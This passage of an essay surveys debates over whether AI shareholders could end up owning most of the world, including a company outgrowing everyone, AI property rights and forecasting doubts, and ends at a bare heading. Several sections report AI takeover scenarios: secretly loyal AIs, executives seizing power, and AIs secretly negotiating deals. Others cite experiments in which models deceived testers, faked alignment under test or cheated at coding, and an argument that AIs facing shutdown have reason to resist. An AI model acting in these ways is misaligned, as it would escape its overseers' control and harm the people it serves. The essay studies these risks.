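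A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total above half. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 72 percent. The analogy is loose, because Britain took four centuries and only went from 1 to 8 percent. An alliance is easier to imagine, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output.

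The leader would also have to limit trade, although no country can make everything it needs. An isolated United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its output was doubling every few weeks, it would soon recover. The threat of a break might also win it a trade deal that let it pull ahead without losing that output.

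Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals who buy access to an AI model can train their own on its output, and those who buy a robot can take it apart. To stop this, a government would have to bar its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

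Davidson doubts that the United States would do that to other democracies, unless a small group had seized power. He thinks an American-led bloc is more likely to extend today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. Even the bloc's members might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

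This argument leaves out war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces eventually. He may be right, but the rivals would expect this and have a strong reason to attack or impose a blockade first.

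### Davidson's single company

A company starts with far less than a country, and Davidson thinks a company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world. He still finds the idea "surprisingly plausible" and describes how it might happen.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and gain a temporary lead from a burst of progress. To keep that lead, it could buy most of the world's AI chips, which it could afford if its demonstrations attracted more investors or its software earned more from each chip. It could also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Meanwhile it would fight antitrust cases in court, warn the government that interference would damage the economy, and try to make the government dependent on its services.

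Developers are still far from buying up the chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. It adds that their share may become much larger within a few years.

With a monopoly, the company would control nearly all of the world's thinking work, because AI would do far more of it than people could. It would still need machines to carry out its plans. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times yearly output. Even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough of it, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines, and own more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up in AI.

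Davidson generously assumes that the company has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches only $1.7 trillion, and passing $400 trillion takes more than eight years. Davidson would therefore bet against the company outgrowing the rest of the world.

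However, the doublings don't have to start at one a month. In the growth model above, with b = 1/3, the growth rate doubles each time capital grows eightfold. Capital that initially doubled every 2.4 months would grow just over 400-fold in nine months.

Davidson now considers the scenario more plausible than he first did. He had reasoned that if the rest of the world got AGI while it still owned more factories than the company, it would build more machines, learn more from building them, and soon have better machines as well. He later decided that this comparison came too early, because the company's AI might still be far ahead when the rest of the world gets AGI. The outcome depends on how much physical capital the company has when the intelligence explosion in software ends and rivals reach roughly the same level. Waiting until then gives the company more time and more capable AI to design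 robots with.

A company also has an advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government has to restrain thousands of firms that want to sell. Poor coordination has until now limited the size of companies, but copies of one AI system may cooperate better than the staff of a large company do.

Christiano raised the obvious obstacle, that a government would seize the company first, and Davidson also thinks it would have very strong reasons to step in. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a company escapes control only if its power grows faster than the threatened governments and competitors can notice, agree and act. Napoleon's expansion, for example, slowed, which gave his enemies time to unite.

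### Kokotajlo's company with a six-month lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 scenario, thought Davidson was too cautious. In a discussion of Davidson's piece, he argued that a company, or even a small country, with a months-long lead in the intelligence explosion might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

The company in Kokotajlo's scenario would sell software, new drugs, films, games and consulting for cash. It would spend the cash on raw materials and human labour to build a robot economy that could soon grow without outside help. It would keep its best AI and industrial technology to itself and sell only the second-best. Once its own economy was larger than the rest of the world's, it would have no more use for money, which might worry its shareholders.

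#### Copying

Kokotajlo pointed out that spies, departing employees and engineers who dismantle products all work at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, rivals would still need months to understand each new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

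Davidson assumed that other countries would have similar AI, either their own or bought from the leader, while Kokotajlo assumed that they would not have it in time. Davidson estimated that, in an explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying might well be too slow in that case. But he argued that once progress in software ran out, the other countries would soon have AI almost as good, and could still catch up if building the robot economy took many more years.

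#### Foreign factories and taxes

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects, for instance, that American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, whose workers would then build the new robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed, the Germans might keep most of the gains. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices, but the German government could still tax what the factories produced.

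Kokotajlo compared this to the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans built in their colonies, which did little to make the colonies their equals. He accepted that foreign governments would collect substantial taxes, but doubted that the money would buy what they needed, because the leader would refuse to sell anything that let them compete. Davidson found the comparison chilling. But if Germany can tax the company's factories, it can also close them. Colonial governments mostly answered to the colonisers, so the comparison holds only if the company already has political or military power over Germany.

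#### Suppliers and sabotage

A developer in a hurry would need other companies' machines and expertise. Davidson's example is ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with one of the developer's competitors. Kokotajlo thought the leading developer could buy ASML, hack it, hire away its staff or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson replied that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that starting again from its suppliers would take many months.

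Kokotajlo also expected the leading developer to hold its rivals back. The developer might persuade the government to merge all American AI projects to beat China, with its own managers in charge and its own AI running on most of the chips. Davidson thought the point about sabotage was perhaps Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because ASML would lose its bargaining power if no competitor was going to catch up.

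Both were much less certain than their arguments might suggest. Kokotajlo gave more than 5 percent but less than 50 percent to an extreme version in which superintelligent AI develops nanobots, tiny self-replicating machines, in under three months. Davidson came to think a company's chances were better than he had first believed, but he would still bet against it. In the case he found most plausible, the company would have a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital, which would double in a month at first and then faster. The doubling time has to shorten because six monthly doublings would bring $250 billion to only $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

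Binder's study supports Davidson here. Binder expects that even if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation alone would need about four years for its first doubling. Kokotajlo would reject Binder's assumption that technology stands still, but much of Kokotajlo's case then depends on inventions that nobody can describe yet.

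### What growth data could show

The premise that larger economies grow faster can be tested, at least once automation is well under way. If growth rises from 3 to 6 percent a year while output doubles, b is 1. If output has to grow eightfold before the growth rate doubles, b is 1/3.

A single jump in growth would not be enough for one developer to outgrow the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise growth to 30 percent a year. If growth then stayed at 30 percent, countries that had all made the jump would keep their relative sizes. Davidson's argument depends on growth continuing to rise after machines have replaced workers. It also depends on the leader growing faster than the countries that buy its AI, which would not happen if the technology spread and sped them all up together.

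National figures do not yet show growth of this kind. The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billionaire Hedge Fund Manager* (2026). The prediction that a company will outgrow the world rests on theory for now.

The AI developers are growing very fast. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn summarises. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* finds that revenue growth at the leading developers sped up in 2026. One explanation it considers is a temporary boost from coding agents, which became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025.

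Revenue growth is a weak sign that a company may be escaping control, though *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* treats it as an early warning. Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue is less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output, and fast sales growth mainly shows that many customers are adopting a new product. Those customers also get to use the AI, which is how technology spreads. The company Kokotajlo describes would keep its best systems off the market, so its sales might even understate its power.

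Better warning signs would be a developer using a growing share of its chips for its own projects, ceasing to sell its strongest models, and buying mines, power stations and robot factories. The most informative figure would be the time its machines took to build an equal stock of machines without human help. A time of one year would fit Binder's estimate, while one month and falling would fit Kokotajlo's.

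## The view that shareholders will not keep what they own

A company that outgrew the rest of the world would enrich its shareholders only if it kept paying them. Several AI researchers doubt that it would, and expect all other property claims to become just as meaningless once superintelligence exists. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes three of them in *Dos Capital*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, complains that people treat property rights as laws of physics, and says they might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, sees no reason to expect ownership to survive a change this large, because historically it has not. Jan Kulveit says people first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and, when they can no longer believe that, tell themselves the same about their AI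 shares.

### Why a stronger party might ignore ownership

A share is worth something only while courts and police can enforce it. If the company's AI could overpower the police, the share would still be on record but would be worthless. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold until the Spanish, who had better weapons, took it. Similarly, a board of directors has the right to dismiss its chief executive, but it might be unable to do so if the chief executive had a superintelligence that obeyed nobody else.

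The sceptics think shareholders will lose what they own whether alignment fails or succeeds. A misaligned superintelligence would have its own aims, and giving galaxies to shareholders would leave it with fewer resources to pursue them. A benevolent one would care about people, but would have no obvious reason to divide resources according to who held shares when it became powerful.

Both halves of this argument are a little hasty. A misaligned AI with modest aims might find it easier to leave people what they have than to take it, and a benevolent AI might honour old claims because people had made plans around them. But an AI could spare people's houses or keep paying their pensions with a tiny part of the solar system's resources, so these possibilities are weak reasons to expect that shareholders would keep whole galaxies.

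Shareholders are more likely to keep what they own if AI follows instructions. Whether they do then depends on who gives the instructions and on whether AIs could still acquire the property legally.

### Losing property lawfully

A superintelligence could know far more than an owner about what an asset is worth, and might be able to persuade the owner to sign almost any contract. If courts upheld every signed contract, they would then uphold the transfer of most human wealth to machines.

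Mowshowitz sees a dilemma in whether to let AIs own property. If they can't, they will find it hard to buy, sell and hire, and an economy in which they do all the work will function badly. If they can, they will end up with all the capital, because the best returns will go to the AIs that set out to earn them.

A modest difference in returns would be enough for AIs to end up with almost all wealth. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth and earn 30 percent a year, while people earn 20 percent, and everyone reinvests everything. The AIs would own half of all wealth after about 57 years and 99 percent after about 115.

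By the time the AIs owned as much as people did, people would still be more than 30,000 times as rich as they were at the start. That would be enough for anyone who only wanted to live well. But Kulveit worries that as people's share of capital falls to zero, so does their share of the capacity for violence, their threats stop working, and they lose control of the state. Mowshowitz adds that the AIs might at some point agree to take whatever human owners had left, while continuing to respect one another's property.

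The example assumes that people cannot match the AIs' returns, but they could if they hired AIs that invested for them faithfully. The human share would then shrink only if people spent a larger fraction of their income than the AIs did. So the argument from lawful trade depends partly on alignment, at least that of the AIs managing people's money. It also depends on governments letting AIs own things for their own benefit, and under present law AIs are themselves property.

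### Control by the people who instruct the AI

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, follows a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain. Late in 2027, the people in charge of OpenBrain's AI notice that the model specification is vague about whose orders the AI should follow. It seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command, which does not include shareholders, and a few people begin to fantasise about taking over the world.

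Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, but drones and robots would obey whoever commanded the AIs that design and pilot them. An executive or a president could also replace subordinates with AIs that never refuse orders, leak information or resign.

The scenario describes two ways of getting such command. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to obey them while appearing to obey everyone else. Those AIs would build successors with the same hidden loyalty, and governments and armies would adopt them without knowing about it. Alternatively, someone could use a formal position. For example, if the specification tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. According to the scenario, this would probably not be illegal, so an AI trained to obey the law might go along with it.

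A quieter takeover could work through politics. Someone with sole access to superintelligent advice could outmanoeuvre every rival, or give rivals advice that subtly harmed them. Elections might continue, but the AIs would fake the results or shape public opinion well enough to make faking them unnecessary.

Developers could train AIs to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or secretly change the goals of later models. They could also give many people access to the strongest systems, so that no faction had much better help than the rest. AI 2027 predicts that many people will push for such precautions, some out of idealism and others because they fear losing out to someone else's power grab.

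Alexander thinks a secret takeover by a chief executive would be much harder than it sounds. In an online exchange with critics in 2026, he pointed out that the plotter would have to put the models' new loyalty in a public document or conspire with everyone who trains and tests them. Members of OpenAI's safety teams have repeatedly quit, criticised the company and founded competitors, so they would be unreliable conspirators. The plotter would also have to either start early and keep the secret for years, or start late and act under close government surveillance. The company would need a lead so large that nobody else could intervene.

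Alexander's critics answered that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people to key posts, and that a plot can consist of steps that each look harmless. For instance, an executive might keep the right to update the official specification and use that right only at the last moment. Alexander's argument is strongest while many people work on training the models, but in AI 2027, AIs do most of that work by the end of 2027. Alexander replied that waiting until then helps a plotter only under implausible assumptions about who has permission to do what.

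A harder case for Alexander is a company whose staff agree to put its interests above everyone else's, because nobody would have to deceive a colleague. Its shareholders might benefit, or the staff might not count them as part of the company.

### The Oversight Committee

Alexander's positive case is that AI may turn out to be aligned in the way developers are already trying to align it, following its specification in the spirit the company intended. The specification would tell the AI roughly what an employer would tell a good remote worker, which is to serve the users well, obey the law, avoid embarrassing the company, and defer to a board that can change these rules in some circumstances. Alexander doubts there will be much time to replace this approach between the first AI that works as well as a good employee and superintelligence. Policymakers would then ask their AIs how to get through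 the transition safely and get excellent advice. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would have a lot of it and partly because nobody would have time for a revolution.

Alexander offers this as one possibility among many, and refers readers to AI 2027's more hopeful ending for the details. In that ending, OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model is misaligned, shuts it down and rebuilds from weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President shuts down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing it and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The President does this under the Defense Production Act, an American law for directing industry in emergencies. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The other companies' leaders agree in return for concessions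 that include a place in the project. Those companies' outside shareholders get, at best, the proceeds of the sale.

Control then passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Every member must approve any change to the specification. Every member can also read the records of all conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others.

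Shareholders do keep what they own. In 2029 the stock market soars, people with the right AI investments pull far ahead of everyone else, and billionaires become trillionaires. But however rich these investors get, they rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". They keep their money because the committee does not want to take it.

In July 2028 the American superintelligence secretly negotiates with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and ready to betray its makers. They agree that the American AI will get property rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI will get the rest. The American AI reports the deal to the White House, but no shareholder takes part in it.

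AI 2027 leaves open who rules in the end and treats two outcomes as plausible. The committee might give up its power if some members favoured democracy and alerted Congress or the press. It might also keep its power for good, because some members are ambitious, others fear what investigators would find out about them, and all have access to superintelligent advice on how to keep power safely. The team's own summary of AI 2027 describes this superintelligence as aligned to senior OpenBrain and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's later work in 2026, say that AI 2027 ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spend the time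 solving alignment and spreading power more widely.

Alexander's reply therefore depends not only on obedient AI but also on a small group with almost unlimited power continuing to respect other people's wealth. One reason it might is that people who distrust one another and have to share something enormous may settle on a rule that already exists, such as dividing the gains by shareholding. Directors may also feel some duty to the shareholders who elected them. But the group's members would own very different amounts of stock, and many of the largest shareholders would not be members, so an equal split within the group seems at least as natural.

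### How well models follow their specifications

Alexander's reply also depends on AIs following their specifications far more reliably than they do now. In the 2026 exchange, critics pointed out, for example, that models still cheat at programming tasks. A defender of the specifications answered that models generally follow them but have learned an exception for coding, because training rewarded the cheating. Developers can reduce the cheating by changing the instructions that models receive during training. But experiments have found that models that learn to cheat at these tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. Alexander agreed that no existing alignment method works in every situation, but claimed that if people find one that does, it may well be an improved version of the current method.

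Other evidence suggests that good behaviour in tests can be misleading. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite experiments in which models deceived people to protect their goals, or appeared aligned only while being tested. These experiments show what models can do in situations researchers designed, but are weaker evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The results matter here because a superintelligence would have to follow its specification even when it was strong enough to ignore it, and nobody can test that in advance.

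AI 2027 predicts that the problem will get worse by default. In its scenario, OpenBrain trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part of the training rewards honesty. When OpenBrain cannot check whether a claim is true, it rewards claims that merely look honest as much as honest ones. The models end up with whatever goals did best in training, which differ from the goals in the specification.

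A perfectly obedient model might still do little to protect shareholders. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to adopt OpenAI's revenue as a goal and not to act as enforcers of the law. These rules are sensible for a chatbot, but a model could follow them exactly and do nothing while somebody else took the shareholders' property.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, start by assuming that alignment has partly failed. They ask how people could live safely alongside capable AIs with different goals, and propose giving those AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

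They argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A developer owns its AI, and if the AI shares 40 percent of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that expects to be shut down has reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have reason to strike first. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it expects to be shut down anyway.

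People could break a promise never to switch an AI off as soon as it became inconvenient. A peace treaty has the same weakness, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore put their hopes in billions of small bargains. For example, people might give an AI computing time for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future bargains.

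One of their examples shows why even enemies might prefer a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect to get 40 percent on average by fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave each more than that. If trade also increased the total by 50 percent, an even split would give each side 75 percent of the original amount.

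The result is different when one side is much stronger. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect to get about 98 percent of all resources by fighting. Without gains from trade, it would prefer peace only if people kept less than 2 percent. That might still be a great deal, but today's shareholders would not own most of the universe.

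Salib and Goldstein accept that sufficiently powerful AIs would have no reason to cooperate. If the first AIs that people consider giving rights to are already that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." Their proposal covers AIs of moderate power and denies them any right to improve or copy themselves freely, since that could make them too strong to bargain with. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, so that an AI that attacked people would always lose something it valued.

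#### What people would have to sell

People can keep trading with AIs only while they have something to offer. At first they could sell resources, but once the AIs had bought the ones they wanted, people would have to offer their labour. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. For example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long.

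An AI can copy itself, so it does not run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of chips. People do not need chips to live, so an AI with too few of them might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If it ran short of energy, the argument would fail, because people need energy too. The AI could do the same work with less energy than people would need, so it would have an incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

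A reader of an online post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends on whether people keep some advantage in producing something. They also pointed to cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever stays expensive to produce, as another reason human services might take a growing share of income.

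This reply fits badly with Trammell and Patel's scenario, in which the owners of capital come to own galaxies. They become that rich because production no longer needs human labour, and Salib and Goldstein say peace breaks down under that same condition. If labour keeps its value, people are safer, but the owners of capital don't get everything.

### Property as insurance for the AIs

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines people living entirely off what they own while AIs with property of their own do all the work. Assadi thinks the AIs would leave human property alone, even if people were no longer useful, because each AI would fear that its own property would be taken next. Assadi works for a company that sells AI training environments to leading developers.

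All the private and state property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't take it is that nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. He cites Russia as a warning. After the revolution, the Bolsheviks seized factories and land, and industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60 percent. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the seizures do not account for all of the decline.

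Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on the podcast AXRP, objected that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed, while AIs could choose to take it only from owners who did nothing useful. Every AI with a job would then know that it was safe.

Assadi answered that no AI could count on keeping its job. Better models would eventually replace it, and it would then be an owner living off its savings, like the humans. The most advanced AIs would not fear replacement, but they would depend on weaker ones that did, and those might refuse to work on the old terms. Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, but Assadi thought the weaker AIs might blow up their data centres first.

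The reply is ingenious, but it depends on the AIs concluding that idle owners in general lose their property, when they could as easily conclude that only humans do.

This defence of property also depends on there being many AIs, none of them strong enough to act alone. Assadi says that a single AI able to defeat everyone would have no practical reason not to steal everything. He gives runaway improvement in AI software only a 5 to 10 percent chance. His reasoning uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above one, progress speeds up by itself. Assadi sees perhaps a 50 percent chance that r has been above one in recent AI research, but he lowers his estimate for runaway improvement because it would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips and with data that the AIs produced themselves. A reader who finds Davidson's or Kokotajlo's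 runaway company plausible should trust this defence much less.

#### Owners who kept their property and owners who lost it

The history of British rule in India gives Assadi some support. Some royal houses lost their independence but kept their lands until 1948. It helped that many of these rulers were useful to the British as local allies. Idle shareholders would not be useful to an AI in that way.

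The Cherokees fared worse, although they had done much of what Assadi recommends. They had treaties with the federal government and had adopted the settlers' farming methods. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. But white Americans kept buying and selling land, and few seem to have worried that theirs would be taken next.

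Assadi concludes that seizure is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one and the two share no legal system. He expects AIs to join the human economy gradually, as workers and trading partners, long before they could take it over. This is a reasonable hope if progress is slow, but the United States took the Cherokees' land after decades of dealings with them.

#### What AI shareholders would give up

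Under Assadi's proposal, AIs would own themselves and keep their wages, so shareholders in an AI developer would lose their stake in its most valuable product. People could still own land, data centres and companies, including the firms that train AIs, but not the AIs themselves.

Filan asked why anybody would then pay to build an AI. Assadi mainly answered that developers would train AIs to want to hand over their wages. He thinks this would be easy with the first models, though later ones might drift away from it. Filan replied that a developer able to do this could probably get its AI to do anything else the developer wanted, and would not need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed that such rights would be largely pointless if alignment were guaranteed to last.

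The law could also give the developer a fixed stake in what each AI earned. If the stake were 10 percent, the AI would have to earn ten times its training cost, after paying for its own computing, before the developer broke even. Such a rule might protect a shareholder's house and savings, but most of the income from AI would go to the AIs.

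## The view that such scenarios are too speculative to rely on

Salib, Goldstein and Assadi all try to work out how powerful AIs would treat people's property, although nobody has experience of a world with such AIs. Some critics doubt that anyone should act on conclusions reached this way.

### Today's law in a transformed world

Ben Thompson doubts that AI able to do everything would stay under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Even if people kept control, he expects that everyone could have almost anything and would come to think about property very differently. He also asks in Stratechery why it would matter who owned the robots if every material desire were already met.

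Property law has changed greatly before. In 1850, American courts enforced the ownership of enslaved people, and by the end of 1865 it was illegal. But many land titles from 1850 are still valid, so a large change in what people may own doesn't necessarily void every older claim. Owners of AI shares would want to know whether their shares will be treated more like those land titles or like the claims to enslaved people, particularly if people come to see AIs as persons.

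This objection applies less to Trammell and Patel, because they describe what would happen if governments did not tax capital heavily, and they want governments to tax it heavily. A warning can be useful even if people heed it and the outcome never happens. The objection is stronger against shareholders who treat the same scenario as a forecast, since they need the law to keep protecting them. Even Scott Alexander, in a comment under the online post *On Owning Galaxies*, defends the survival of property rights only as one of many possible scenarios.

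### Six assumptions at 70 percent each

*Dos Capital* quotes a more general complaint from Seb Krier, who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind. He says people who write about the world after AGI keep extrapolating, and that each step adds assumptions that could change the result. By the end, readers may forget how much the conclusion depends on them. Krier compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. He thinks long-term predictions are useful for showing what might happen, but rarely a good enough basis for decisive action now.

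Shareholders could come to own galaxies only if all six of the assumptions set out earlier hold, from machines replacing labour to governments leaving large fortunes alone. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. At 60 percent each it would be 5 percent, and at 90 percent each it would be 53 percent. The result is more than ten times higher at 90 percent than at 60, and nobody can check which is the better guess.

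Some outcomes need fewer assumptions. For example, owners of capital could end up with almost everything on Earth even if no AI developer kept its lead and nobody ever owned a star. That leaves four assumptions, and if each has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent.

The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the arrival of AGI is equally likely to be orderly or chaotic, and each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding if it is orderly and a 45 percent chance if it is chaotic. Each still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all six hold rises to 37 percent.

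| How six assumptions with a 70 percent chance each are related | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| They conflict, so that at least one always fails | 0% |
| They are independent | 12% |
| An orderly transition makes all of them likelier | 37% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 70% |

Thompson's objection lowers the figure, because he thinks AI able to replace all labour would make existing property law less likely to last. Other links between the assumptions raise it. It is hard to be confident even whether 12 percent is too high or too low.

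Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages usually get a number that is too low. His example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about an even chance and arrived at 2 percent. But he should have estimated each later stage by assuming that Trump had already survived the earlier ones, and a candidate who had done that would be much stronger than the one Silver was picturing. Trump won the nomination, though one upset cannot prove that 2 percent was wrong.

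The method can work if people use it carefully. Jeff Kaufman used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would succeed. In a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he explained that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others.

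Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, also estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 95 percent, and multiplying them gave a 0.4 percent chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. After three years of rapid progress, that looks far too low. One bad estimate can greatly distort the result. If a step they put at 16 percent really had an 80 percent chance, the result would be five times as high.

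Several routes to the same outcome also raise the figure. With three independent routes to an extreme concentration of wealth, each with a 12 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 32 percent. However, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up when there are many routes. Someone who gives ten routes a 5 percent chance each and adds them will get 50 percent, but if each really has a 2 percent chance, the true figure is below 20 percent. The routes in this debate are also not independent, since nearly all of them need machines to replace labour.

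Krier's argument is a good reason not to be confident in any detailed story about AI and wealth. This applies equally to reassuring stories, such as one in which wages hold up, voters stay in charge and AI profits are competed away. The actual outcome will probably differ from all of these stories, but people still have to decide what to prepare for.

### What people could have known in 1850

Andrew Cote makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows which technologies will exist. Someone in 1850 might have predicted that in two hundred years any country without huge coal reserves would be terribly poor, because they couldn't imagine an economy based on anything besides coal, steel, railways and steam engines. Cote sees the same mistake in predictions of endless rockets, robots and Dyson swarms, which are vast clouds of solar collectors around a star. He also claims that only conscious observers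 can do the most valuable things in physical reality, but this is more speculative than the predictions he criticizes.

The economist Robin Hanson answered that we know much more than people did in 1850. More likely than not, nothing can travel faster than light, thermodynamics limits how much work anyone can do, and we roughly know where the main sources of usable energy are. Mowshowitz agrees, barring unexpected new physics. The comparison with 1850 supports Hanson in one way, because physicists then did not know what made the Sun shine.

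We can estimate from physical limits roughly how much there is to own, but not what people will pay for or who will own it. An investor in 1850 who correctly predicted that energy would always matter could still have lost money on coal. Similarly, even if wealth will ultimately depend on matter and energy, it might be a mistake today to buy shares in a company that owns little of either. Future jobs are just as hard to predict. Thompson notes that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did two centuries later, when most of the others had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have named.

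Engineers have sometimes predicted technologies long before they were built. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion in 1903 and calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not, 41 years before any rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites above the equator for worldwide communication about 19 years before it was done. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts.

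It also responds to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build some technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This argument supports predictions about engineering, where extra ability can only help, but not about who would own the results, because a smarter AI could build the same factory faster and then refuse to hand it over.

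### Acting on a small chance

Even a 1 percent chance that a small group takes lasting control of most resources could justify some precautions, because everyone else would lose so much and might never get it back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues against waiting, because some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A developer that already controlled most resources would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

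Large stakes don't show which precautions would help, though. Thompson is especially doubtful about acting now because he thinks AI badly needs more investment, which a heavy tax on capital might discourage. Daniel Eth, whom *Dos Capital* also quotes, says he has no idea whether taxing wealth or consumption would be better after AGI. Krier's caution seems right for measures that would be expensive or hard to undo. It is much less persuasive against drafting a power-sharing agreement, since little would be lost if the danger never arrived.

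The same reasoning could lead investors to pay for a small chance of an enormous return on AI shares, but only if that return would be worth something to them in the scenario where they received it.

### How well people have forecast AI

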